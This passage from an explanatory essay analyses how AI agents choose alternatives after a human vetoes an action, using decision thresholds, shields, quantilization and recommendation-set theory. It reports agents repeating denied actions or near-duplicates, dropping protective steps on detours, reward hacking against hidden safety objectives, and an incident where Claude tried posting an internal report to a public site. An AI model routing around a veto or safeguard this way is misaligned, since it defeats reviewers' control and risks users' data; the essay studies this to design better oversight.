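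Later results are less impressive. Wolman (2015), in *Appropriateness of imaging orders not improved by clinical decision support systems*, summarizes a study in which doctors changed or cancelled only about 6% of the scans that software had judged inappropriate. They did so twice as often when the software could suggest another scan. In a trial at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, suggesting other treatments reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions by 5 percentage points more than education alone, a difference that could be chance. Requiring a written justification reduced them by 7 points more than education alone, which is very unlikely to be chance. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, likewise associates prompts for a justification with more appropriate prescribing than suggested alternatives.

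Doctors also have reasons for refusing to cut back on a medication. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) examines a trial in which prompts to do so had no measurable effect. Clinicians disagreed with the suggestion in 308 of the 565 comments they left, most commonly because the patient had no symptoms or was doing well. Offering a different drug would not have addressed that objection, because these clinicians saw no problem to solve.

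A firm block can work without offering an alternative, but it can also delay treatment that patients need. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a near-total block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The hospital's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

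### When to stop, ask or propose

Horvitz worked out a way to weigh such costs against each other. From the words in an email, LookOut estimated *p*, the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Each combination of what the system does and what the user wants then gets a utility, a number that expresses how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utility of acting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by probability:

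EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form, and the system should choose whichever is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold above which it should act:

*p*\* = loss / (loss + gain)

The gain is how much better acting is than doing nothing if the user wants the service, and the loss is how much worse acting is if they don't.

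Asking the user first is a third option. A question typically bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted action does, but it serves an interested user less well than acting immediately. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the action is in a middle range. The system does nothing below the lower threshold of that range and acts above the upper one. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz studied the timing of offers but reports no test of whether the thresholds made users better off.

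To adapt this to the moment after a veto, replace "act" with "propose an alternative", and let *p* be the probability that the reviewer wants another proposal and would accept the one the agent has ready. The question is "Why not?", to which the reviewer can also answer "Leave it". These utilities are invented:

| Response | If the reviewer would accept the proposal | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.2 | 1 |
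| Ask why | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Propose | 1 | 0.4 |

Compared with stopping, asking gains 0.6 if the reviewer would accept the proposal and loses 0.2 if not, so the lower threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Compared with asking, proposing gains 0.2 if the reviewer would accept and loses 0.4 if not, so the upper threshold is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. The table slightly overstates the value of stopping, because a reviewer who would reject this proposal may still want a different one.

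Suppose there is an 80% chance that the server's reviewer wants another proposal. By the earlier estimates, which allowed for mistaken vetoes, moving the folder to cheaper storage has an 82% chance of being acceptable, since only a ban on changes would rule it out. If these two chances are independent, *p* is 0.80 × 0.82, or about 66%. Asking is then worth 0.80 and proposing 0.79, but the estimates are too rough to show which is better. Deleting a different folder that nobody needs has only a 45% chance of being acceptable, because a ban on irreversible deletions would rule it out too. *p* is then 36% and proposing is worth 0.62, so the agent should clearly ask first. Proposing unasked makes sense when the alternative would be acceptable under nearly every objection the agent can think of.

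The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that inaction does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If an unwanted proposal were worth 0 to a busy reviewer instead of 0.4, the upper threshold would rise to 80%, as long as a question was still only a minor nuisance. If the disk were about to fill up, the delay might reduce the value of a question to 0.6 for a reviewer who would have accepted the proposal, and the upper threshold would fall to 50%.

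Acting on an alternative without asking hardly ever passes this test. If the reviewer would have accepted the alternative anyway, skipping the approval might save them a click, which adds perhaps 0.05 to the value of proposing it. If the agent is wrong, it may destroy data, an outcome valued at −10 on the same scale. The agent would therefore have to be more than 99% sure, just after a veto has shown that its last guess was wrong. Even if it were that sure, it would still not have the reviewer's permission to act.

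### Four hard cases

Suppose a surgical robot has made an incision and proposes clamping a blood vessel, and the surgeon vetoes the clamp. The patient is bleeding, so stopping is dangerous and loses its usual advantage. Asking why takes time that the patient may not have. The surgeon can judge an alternative quickly but probably already has a plan, so it may be most useful for the robot to offer control of the instruments. Microsoft warns that handovers go wrong when the signal comes too late or the person doesn't know how to take over. Until the surgeon takes over, the robot has to do something, such as keep pressure on the vessel. Because that is also an action, the surgeon should approve it before the operation as what the robot will do when told to stop.

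An agent has less reason to propose an alternative when a clean-up can wait. If the server's disk has a month of room left, stopping might be worth 0.8 even to a reviewer who would have accepted the alternative. Asking is then never better than stopping, and proposing is better only if *p*, the chance that the reviewer would accept, exceeds 75%. At 66%, the agent should stop and leave its alternatives in a note. If the disk had been nearly full, the same agent should have proposed moving the folder straight away, because the threshold drops to 50% when asking would take valuable time.

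A user who asks an agent to buy headphones and then vetoes the order at the checkout may dislike this pair or may no longer want headphones at all. If the veto came straight after the total price appeared, the user might welcome a cheaper pair. If the user had already approved the model, the price and the delivery date, a change of mind is more likely, and *p* could easily be below 25%. The agent should then stop, because doing nothing does this user no harm, while a second offer puts some pressure on them to buy. When the signs are mixed, it is better to ask whether the user still wants headphones than to suggest another pair.

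Emergencies are the hardest case. Suppose pressure is rising in a chemical tank and, with twenty seconds left, the operator vetoes the agent's proposal to open a valve. The operator can see people working next to the outlet, and the agent can't. Asking why could use up the time, but a second proposal might be a valve that vents onto the same people. Acting without asking is most tempting here, just when the agent has learned that the operator knows something it doesn't. Much of the difficulty goes away if the agent shows two or three options from the start, so that the others stay on the screen after a veto, and if the operator has decided beforehand what the agent may do when nobody answers. Without this preparation, the agent should propose the option least like the vetoed one and leave the decision to the operator.

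## Why the next-best action often repeats the fault

The easiest way for an agent to find an alternative is to return to the list its first choice came from, remove the vetoed action and propose the next item. This takes almost no extra work because the agent has already ranked the options.

Suppose the server agent scored each option by the gigabytes it would free, with a deduction for time and money. The scores below are invented. The other columns show whether the reviewer would accept each option under each of the three reasons the agent has considered for the veto.

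| Option | Score | If someone needs the backups | If the reviewer forbids irreversible deletions | If nothing may change tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backups (vetoed) | 400 | No | No | No |
| Delete all the backups but the latest | 380 | Only if the latest is enough | No | No |
| Delete the backups over two years old | 300 | Only if the newer ones are enough | No | No |
| Move the folder to cheaper storage | 250 | Yes | Yes | No |
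| Delete a different folder that nobody needs | 200 | Yes | No | No |
| Compress the folder | 120 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ask for a bigger disk | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent would next propose deleting all the backups but the latest. If the reviewer vetoed that as well, it would propose deleting the ones over two years old. It would suggest moving the folder only after a third veto, though the reviewer might have approved that straight away.

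Deleting all but the latest backup scores almost as well as deleting everything because it removes almost the same files. Actions with similar scores are often similar in other ways too, including the feature that the reviewer objects to and the score leaves out. A *near-duplicate* is an alternative that differs from the vetoed action in form but shares that feature. Near-duplicates tend to rank just below the first choice.

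Agents built on language models rarely keep an explicit list of candidate actions, and they don't always rule out an action after a human denies it. In the customer-service experiment by Sankar and colleagues, one of the Qwen models tried each denied action 1.9 times on average when it received no reason for the denial.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The *nearest unblocked strategy* is the permitted action most similar to a forbidden one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a website about AI alignment, argues that a system searching for the highest-scoring action will tend to choose it next. The process runs as follows:

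1. The system has a utility function *U*₁, which gives every outcome a number, and it finds the option *X*₁ that scores highest.
2. People notice that *X*₁ is bad. They write a penalty *P*₁ that lowers the score of everything they regard as similar, so the system now maximises *U*₂ = *U*₁ + *P*₁.
3. The system settles on something acceptable, and the problem seems to be over.
4. The system becomes more capable and can consider more options. One of them, *X*₂, has nearly everything that made *X*₁ score well but lies just outside the penalty.
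5. People write a second penalty *P*₂, and the process repeats.

In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and helps take out the garbage until it is clever enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for heroin, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. Each penalty covers what the programmers have thought of so far, but the AI's goal still counts a drugged brain as a happy one.

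A veto excludes even less than these penalties do, because by itself it rules out only one action. The server agent also doesn't need to get smarter to find a near-duplicate, because several are already on its list. But the reviewer sees each new proposal before the agent acts on it. Arbital concedes that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users and never deceived them, but advises against relying on this.

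Arbital gives three conditions under which the problem should be expected:

- The system searches for actions that meet some criterion, so when one is blocked, the search can find a similar one that meets the same criterion.
- The domain is too rich for people to describe everything close to the blocked action. In tic-tac-toe, you can forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job. Nobody can list every way of losing a backup.
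- People can't give the system an exact definition of what they want. A chess program has one, since the rules define a win. But suppose a weak program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for bad reasons. If you forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same bad reasons.

The server agent meets all three. "Free disk space" is only a rough substitute for "keep everyone's work going without losing anything they need".

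Adding "and nothing like that" to a veto may not prevent the next action from repeating the fault. According to Arbital, such phrases are short only for people who already share the speaker's idea of what is alike. "Poisonous" is one word, but an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be enormously complicated. Understanding the phrase isn't always enough either. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to the closest thing the law still permits, though they may know what the legislators wanted. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training, where a penalty on one form of a fault can favour another form that the penalty misses.

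Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he mostly agreed with the reasoning but doubted that the problem would come up. To him, a system that maximises an explicit goal, with a penalty for each bad way of reaching it, "looks totally doomed" for this and many other reasons, and he expected sensible people to work on other designs. He therefore took the article as an argument against that approach, not as evidence of a problem that every approach must solve.

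The article's author answered that the disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Christiano favoured approval agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly. The author bet that these agents would also turn out to maximise something once someone worked out their design in more detail. If so, an approval agent whose first choice was blocked could move on to the action with the next-highest predicted approval, even if an error in the prediction had raised that action's score.

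Evidence from today's agents partly supports each side. As Christiano expected, developers don't build language models by writing down a utility function and patching it. But Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found that such models can still pursue the visible score in ways that undermine what the designers wanted. They converted a well-known set of safety tests for learning agents into text. Without any training on the tasks, the models scored well on the reward they could see and worse on a hidden safety objective. Training on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models settled on strategies that brought early reward before discovering safer ones.

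Users can also recreate the doomed design in their instructions, whatever kind of model they use. For example, "Free 200 gigabytes, but not by deleting that folder, and not by deleting most of it either" is an explicit goal with two prohibitions patched onto it.

### Planners that return to their plan

Planning software works out a sequence of actions from an exact model of a task. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a way for such software to explain why it did not do what a user would have done. The software follows its plan up to the disputed step, inserts the user's action, and plans again from there. The user can then compare the two plans.

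The planner may simply undo the user's action and carry on with its original plan. Forbidding it to return to the state in which the user stepped in doesn't solve this, because the planner can take a different path and rejoin the original plan after *k* steps. One suggestion is to show the user the cost of both plans and let them insert further actions.

Inserting an action is a correction rather than a veto, but something similar could happen on the server. Suppose the reviewer vetoes the deletion and tells the agent to compress the folder instead. That frees some space but not enough, so the agent plans again. Its goal hasn't changed, so deletion still scores best as the quickest way to free the rest, and the agent deletes the compressed folder. The reviewer has delayed the loss of the backups by one step.

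Fox and colleagues also give an example closer to a veto. In a standard test problem with two planetary rovers, the planner sent Rover 0 to collect a rock sample. To show why it had not sent Rover 1 instead, the researchers removed Rover 0's sampling action and reran the planner. The new plan took 63 time units instead of 53 and left Rover 0 idle. When they required Rover 0 to take part, the planner had it drive to the sampling site and stop, which met the requirement but achieved nothing. When they required it to do something useful, the planner found no plan, because collecting the rock sample was the only useful job Rover 0 could do.

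If a veto removes the only good way of doing something, or makes the task much slower, the agent should report that along with its alternative, because a reviewer would want to know.

Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, adds the user's objection to the model before planning again. The user can bar an action from the whole plan, limit how often it occurs, or allow it only after a certain time. The last option would suit a reviewer who vetoed the deletion because of tonight's job. An action barred from the whole plan can't return after *k* steps, but a near-duplicate under another name can. Sarwar studies hybrid systems, which combine separate decisions with continuous quantities such as speed, and no general procedure can always determine whether a plan exists for them. If the planner finds no plan, the objection may have ruled out every plan, or the planner may have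 missed one.

### A failed upload

Agents also search for substitutes after technical failures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

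Nobody had vetoed the upload, but Claude was searching for an alternative to a failed action, as an agent does after a veto. A public site is a close substitute for an internal drive if people only need to be able to open the report, but a bad one if the report has to stay inside the company. The internal drive met that second condition automatically, so the condition only became important once Claude looked for something else. Anthropic presents the incident as a success for its automated check and does not say how often such attempts occur.

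Switching tools after a failure is common and usually harmless. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) deliberately caused tool failures in three agent systems. In two of them, the agent switched to a different tool after 33% of failures. It retried the same tool after 24% of failures in one system and 18% in the other, and otherwise finished without using another tool. In the third system, switching was the most common response.

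A substitute action becomes risky when it lacks a safeguard. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made protective steps fail, such as backing up a file before changing it. The agent then took the sensitive action without protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs in which failures occurred at random. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed its task, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed the missing safeguard.

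When an action fails for technical reasons, a similar action is often what the user wants, because nothing was wrong with the action itself. An agent that treats a veto as just another obstacle will also respond to it with a similar action, which may have the same fault the user objected to.

### Where a ranked list is enough

Taking the next item on the list can work well if somebody has defined the fault completely. Early examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes an automated check called a shield. The program ranks possible actions, and the shield selects the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield selects a safe action that is not on the list. In another version, the shield gives the program a list of safe actions before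 it chooses.

The designers define safety beforehand in formal logic, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation later. In one of their examples, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The remaining actions can't repeat the fault because the definition covers every way of overflowing, but nobody could write a similar definition covering everything a reviewer might object to.

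Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used human judgement instead of a formal definition. A person watched a program learn three Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life. A second program then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The researchers replaced blocked actions differently in each game:

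- In Pong, the replacement was always to move up.
- In Space Invaders, where the player was not allowed to shoot its own barriers, the replacement was the program's own action without the shot.
- In Road Runner, the program had to choose again, which is close to taking the next action on the list.

There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the blocked fault eventually returned in a form that an early version of the check missed. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the check's training data, the program still lost lives, but at a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. These results aren't a fair comparison of the three methods, because the dangers in Road Runner were also more varied. Still, the Space Invaders method is a good model for proposing alternatives, since it removes the objectionable part of the action and keeps the rest.

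Later shields need less advance knowledge. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes shields that set the probability of unsafe actions to zero and scale up the probabilities of the others, with a default behaviour if no action is left. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate lower and upper bounds on the risk of each action from experience. If the limit is 20% and the estimate runs from 10% to 30%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The program then takes the best action that remains. If no action is safe enough, the shield allows those almost as safe as the safest. A moving robot may have no better choice, but the server agent can usually leave the disk alone for a while, so it should say so and stop if it finds no acceptable alternative.

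Newer systems leave more of the intervention to software. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent decides when to interrupt a robot and selects the corrective action, and a human steps in only as a last resort. *OSGuard* (2026) applies a check to agents that operate computers. If the check blocks an action, it explains why in words, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same point, up to a fixed number of retries. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) uses a similar loop and alerts a human with the full history when the retries run out. In both loops, the agent can use the explanation to form a new proposal, whereas a ranked list made before the veto can't take it into account.

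### Excluding the reason for the veto

The agent can rule out every option that shares the feature the reviewer objected to, not just the vetoed action. If the reviewer forbids irreversible deletions, this removes four options from the server agent's table, including the vetoed one, and moving the folder becomes the best remaining option. If the agent doesn't know which possible reason explains the veto, it can consider only options acceptable under all of them, but then only the bigger disk is left.

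*Strategy Masking* (2025) tested a version of this on a program that plays a game in which players can lie. Its method splits the program's score into parts and changes the weight of one part, instead of forbidding particular moves. When the researchers gave lying a negative weight, lies fell to nearly zero. They report that the method can change the program's behaviour without making it play worse. The server agent, by contrast, will probably free less space if it doesn't delete anything.

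Agent security researchers take a similar view. Ma and colleagues argue that a safety requirement should attach to the effect of an action, not to the steps an agent takes to produce it. In their tests, a system built on this principle had no loss of protection in 576 runs, compared with 97 losses in 288 runs without it. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, recommend that a denial cover the effect as well as the refused action. They found that a memory of denied effects stopped the repeats, while agents still recovered from ordinary faults in 81% of runs, compared with 83% without any defence.

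The main weakness of filtering alternatives by the reason for a veto is that the agent may get the reason wrong. If it assumes the reviewer vetoed deleting a backup folder because someone needs the backups, when the reviewer actually objects to irreversible deletions, it will keep "delete a different folder" on its list. The agent also has to recognise which alternatives share the fault. A program can check whether an action deletes a file, but not whether someone will need the file next year.

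Exclusions can also accumulate until no actions remain. *RLVP* (2026) found that agents trained with penalties can collapse into inaction, since the easiest way to avoid a bad step is to take no steps. Its remedy is to also reward a specific acceptable action and make sure the agent can reach it. For the server agent, this would mean learning from approvals as well as vetoes.

### Planning again from the goal

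The agent can also discard its list and start from the purpose of the task. Freeing disk space is only a means of keeping the teams' programs running. With that in mind, the agent might notice a program that writes enormous log files or find that one team's data could move to another server, neither of which would appear on a list of things to delete.

Planning again can produce the same plan, as the planner that returned to its original course shows. This will happen unless the veto changes the goal, the options or the scores, so the agent has to carry the inferred reason for the veto into the new search. Planning again also takes time and discards checks that the agent has already made. A broader goal can also lead the agent to take more drastic actions. An agent asked to free some space should not conclude that it may shut down another team's program, even if that would keep everything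 else running.

Sometimes the reviewer objects to the task rather than the plan, so no new plan will help. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) separates the two cases with an automated check. If the plan needs revising, the agent receives feedback with a list of the tools it has already used and a suggestion to consider others. If the whole task is harmful, the agent must stop using tools and explain why it can't comply. A human's bare "No" doesn't show which case applies, so the agent may need to ask before planning again.

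### Approved categories

Arbital recommends limiting AI systems to approved kinds of action, instead of allowing everything except a list of forbidden ones. The company that owns the server could approve compressing files, moving them to two named storage systems, and emptying the temporary directory. After a veto, the agent would choose its alternative from these. It would never propose deleting all but the latest backup, because deleting backups isn't an approved action.

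It would also never propose a bigger disk unless somebody had thought to approve that. Approved categories can be too narrow to include good ideas or so broad that they let bad ones in. For example, "upload the report to another location" would have included the public code-sharing site in Anthropic's incident. Anthropic now checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before it lets an agent send code there.

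In practice, users seem to make their categories too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were practically equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode helps by setting aside the broadest rules, but this also shows that a user's approval of a category can be weak evidence that everything in it is acceptable.

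An action from an approved category may still not address the reason for the veto. For example, moving files to cheaper storage could be wrong tonight if the reviewer wants no changes until the job ends, even if it would be fine on any other day.

### Sampling from good actions

Another approach is *quantilization*, in which the agent picks at random from the higher-scoring part of a set of ordinary actions instead of always choosing the top one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser might find a strategy that causes one, but an agent that stays close to what ordinary traders do probably won't.

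The method needs a fraction *q* and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if, say, a competent person were choosing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses a definition in which the agent sorts the actions by expected utility and draws from the top *q* of the base distribution. With *q* = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of why this can help. The example has three options, each with a score equal to 0.6 times its true acceptability plus 0.4 times a misleading number.

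| Option | Base probability | True acceptability | Misleading number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A maximiser always chooses C, the least acceptable option. Under quantilization with *q* = 0.1, C makes up 0.02 of the top 0.1 of probability and A makes up the other 0.08, so the agent chooses C 20% of the time and A 80%. The average acceptability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, twice the maximiser's and higher than the 0.74 from copying the base distribution. With *q* = 0.5, the agent chooses A 96% of the time and the average rises to 0.88. With *q* = 0.02, it always chooses C again.

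In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so a harmful action that is rare there stays fairly rare.

The hard part is choosing *q*. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that limited optimisation of a flawed measure can still improve results, even where a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe by maximising it. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm. In the example, *q* = 0.5 is better than *q* = 0.1, but you can only see this because the table includes the true acceptability.

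Quantilization also does nothing about faults that are common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case with five possible outputs in which the score overrates one that is already common. One limited method of optimisation reduced the true value from 0.31 to 0.04. This is a serious problem after a veto because deleting old backups is an ordinary thing for an administrator to do, so a sample of ordinary actions would include many near-duplicates of the vetoed action. A better base distribution would be what administrators do after being told to leave the backups alone, but few companies are likely to have enough records of that.

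### Candidates that only look different

Asking a language model for more alternatives doesn't guarantee more variety. If you ask for five alternatives to deleting the backups, it may suggest pruning the archive, clearing out stale snapshots and shortening the retention period, all of which delete backups. Developers commonly train language models with sustained reinforcement learning, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that such training favours narrow, repetitive patterns over exploration.

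The agent can compare actions by their effects instead of their wording. For each candidate, it would record which data would change, whether anyone could undo the change, who would be affected, when it would happen and what it would cost. Pruning the archive would match the vetoed deletion, while compressing the folder would not. The agent could drop the repeats before ranking the rest.

Candidates can differ from one another and still all be bad, and the comparison may leave out the feature that matters. Whether two actions are near-duplicates also depends on the reason for the veto. "Delete the folder tomorrow morning" differs from the first choice only in timing. It is a near-duplicate if someone needs the backups, but it may be the best alternative if the reviewer only wanted tonight's job to finish first. A filter that removed everything similar to the vetoed action would discard it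 even then.

The descriptions may also be wrong, especially if the same model writes both the candidates and their descriptions. If it works from the false premise that a second copy of the backups exists, it will describe every deletion as reversible. Asking it to reconsider may produce the same mistake, so the agent should check that the second copy exists before relying on it.

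## Choosing and ranking the alternatives to show

Once the agent has a list of candidates without the obvious repeats, it has to decide which to show, how many, and in what order. The right choice depends on the reviewer as well as the options, because the best proposal for someone who reads carefully can be a bad one for someone who clicks "Yes" on whatever comes first.

### What a proposal is worth if the reviewer can still say no

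Suppose the server agent has three candidate actions and assumes vetoes are never mistaken. The possible reasons for this veto then have the probabilities worked out earlier, shown again in the column headings. The table gives invented values for how much better or worse each action would be than leaving the disk alone, which counts as 0.

| Option | Someone needs the backups (0.4) | No irreversible deletions (0.4) | No changes tonight (0.2) | Value if accepted unread | Value if the reviewer chooses well |
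|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old logs | 6 | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Compress the backups | 4 | 4 | −4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Delete all the backups but the latest | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

If the reviewer accepts a proposal unread, its value is the average over the three cases, weighted by their probabilities. For deleting the logs, that is 0.4 × 6 − 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, the same as doing nothing. A reviewer who knows the real reason and chooses well would veto the deletion in the second and third cases, which replaces the −5 and the −2 with 0 and raises the value to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Compression has a higher value than deletion with either reviewer.

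Suppose the agent shows both. The reviewer picks the logs if someone needs the backups, picks compression if they object to irreversible deletions, and vetoes both if nothing may change tonight. The pair is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.0, more than either alone. Adding a third option, deleting all the backups but the latest, doesn't change this value because the reviewer would never choose it.

These figures are examples of the *expected utility of selection*, the average value of the best option in a set, on the assumption that the person picks the one best for them. For a set *S*,

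EUS(*S*) = E[max over *a* in *S* of *u*(*a*)]

where *u*(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the person and E is the average over what the system thinks that person might want. On the server, *S* always includes the no-action option, because the reviewer can veto everything else. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, also give a general version for people who make mistakes. It multiplies the probability that the person selects each option by the value the option can be expected to have when they do, and adds up the results.

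Reviewers' mistakes make long lists less attractive. Suppose the reviewer picks each wrong option, including a wrong veto, 5% of the time. Offering both logs and compression is then worth about 3.5 instead of 4.0, and offering compression alone is worth 3.0. Adding the near-duplicate to the pair lowers the value to 2.9, because the reviewer sometimes picks it by accident. Even a harmless third option may add very little. If a bigger disk is worth 1 whatever the reason for the veto, adding it to the pair raises the value from 4.0 to 4.2 for a perfect reviewer, but by only about 0.01 for one who makes mistakes at this rate.

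A longer list may also get less attention. Suppose some reviewers read the proposals and choose well, while the rest accept the first item. If the agent lists compression first, adding a second option helps unless it cuts the share who read the proposals by more than half. For example, if 80% would read a single proposal, compression alone is worth 3.04 on average, and the pair is worth more if over 40% read it.

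Another reason to leave out options that nobody should choose is that they may change how a reviewer judges the rest. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, start from evidence that people's choices depend on which options appear together as well as on each option's value. Deleting some logs may look modest next to a proposal to delete nearly all the backups, and a reviewer may then approve a log deletion they would have vetoed on its own. The formula for a perfect chooser gives the near-duplicate a value of zero, but it could have a negative effect on the rest of the list. Kleinberg and colleagues are fairly optimistic that software can learn such habits. They prove that when options differ along a single dimension, an algorithm can learn how a person compares them about as efficiently as it could learn that the person always picks the largest.

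### Why the highest scorers make a poor list

A common way to build a list is to rank the options by average value and show the top few. In the server example, compression averages 2.4, a bigger disk 1 and log deletion 0. A list of the top two, compression and the disk, is worth 3.4 to a reviewer who chooses well. A list of compression and log deletion is worth 4.0, because log deletion is the best answer to one of the objections, while the disk is a mediocre answer to all of them.

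Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate the same point with four laptops, in an example taken from Price and Messinger. Each has a score for battery life and one for processor speed:

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Average for an unknown buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

The buyer is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a travelling executive, who cares only about battery life. Laptops 2 and 3 have the highest averages, but if a shop showed those two, either buyer's best option would be worth only 0.6. If it showed laptops 1 and 4 instead, each buyer would find one worth 1. According to Viappiani and Boutilier, showing the options with the highest averages is right only if the person picks from the list at random.

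They also distinguish variety in the options' features from variety in the people the options suit. A good set contains something for each kind of person the system thinks it might be dealing with. For example, two backup folders may have different formats and belong to different teams, but a reviewer who forbids irreversible deletions would reject deleting either.

Finding the best set takes a long time when there are many options, because the number of possible sets grows quickly. A greedy method is much faster. It starts with the best single option and keeps adding whichever option raises the expected utility of selection most. For people who choose without mistakes, Viappiani and Boutilier prove that a greedy set of *k* options achieves at least 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^*k* of the best possible value. This guarantee is 75% for two options and 70% for three, and it never falls below 1 − 1/*e*,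 or about 63%. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an option adds no more to a set than it would to a smaller set inside it.

With the laptops, the greedy method starts with one of the two compromises and then adds an extreme, which gives 0.8 instead of 1. With the server, it finds the best pair, since it starts with compression and then adds the logs. The guarantee still holds when the reviewer can veto everything, if we measure value as the improvement over doing nothing. An agent with seven candidates hardly needs the greedy method, because it can check all 21 pairs.

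### The best list is also the best question

The agent can also learn about a reviewer's preferences from which option they choose. If they pick deleting the logs over compression, they probably don't object to irreversible deletions. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under certain assumptions, the best set of *k* options to recommend is also the most informative set of *k* options to ask about, so the agent doesn't have to offer worse options to learn more. They measure how informative a question is by how good the system's single best recommendation would be, on average, once it had the answer.

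The proof starts with any set of options used as a question. For each possible answer, the system works out what it would recommend next, and these recommendations form a new set. If the person chooses directly from the new set, they do at least as well as they would by answering the question and taking the system's recommendation, since that recommendation is in the set and they may prefer another. So for every question there is a list of recommendations at least as valuable. Conversely, any list is at least as valuable when used as a question as when used as a recommendation, because the system can recommend whatever the person picks. The best list and the best question therefore have the same value, and the best list achieves it in both roles.

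The result also saves computing time, since good lists are easier to find than good questions. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that, for a database of 506 items, finding the best question takes two weeks by evaluating questions directly and two days by searching for the best list instead. The greedy method takes less than a second.

The result assumes that the person has stable preferences and that the system assigns a sensible probability to each preference they might have. These assumptions matter a good deal after a veto. The result also covers only the next question, so a set that looks worse now might lead to better questions later.

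How much mistakes weaken the result depends on how the person makes them. If the person picks each wrong option with the same small probability, the best list of *at most* *k* options to recommend is still the best list of at most *k* to ask about. If their mistakes follow the logistic curve used earlier for vetoes, with reliability β, the best list to recommend may be slightly worse to ask about than the best question. For two options, the shortfall is at most 0.28/β. This is a small difference, since a person comparing two options that far apart in value would pick the worse one 43% of the time. Still, in one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples with very unreliable choices, the best pair to recommend and the best pair to ask about have no option in common.

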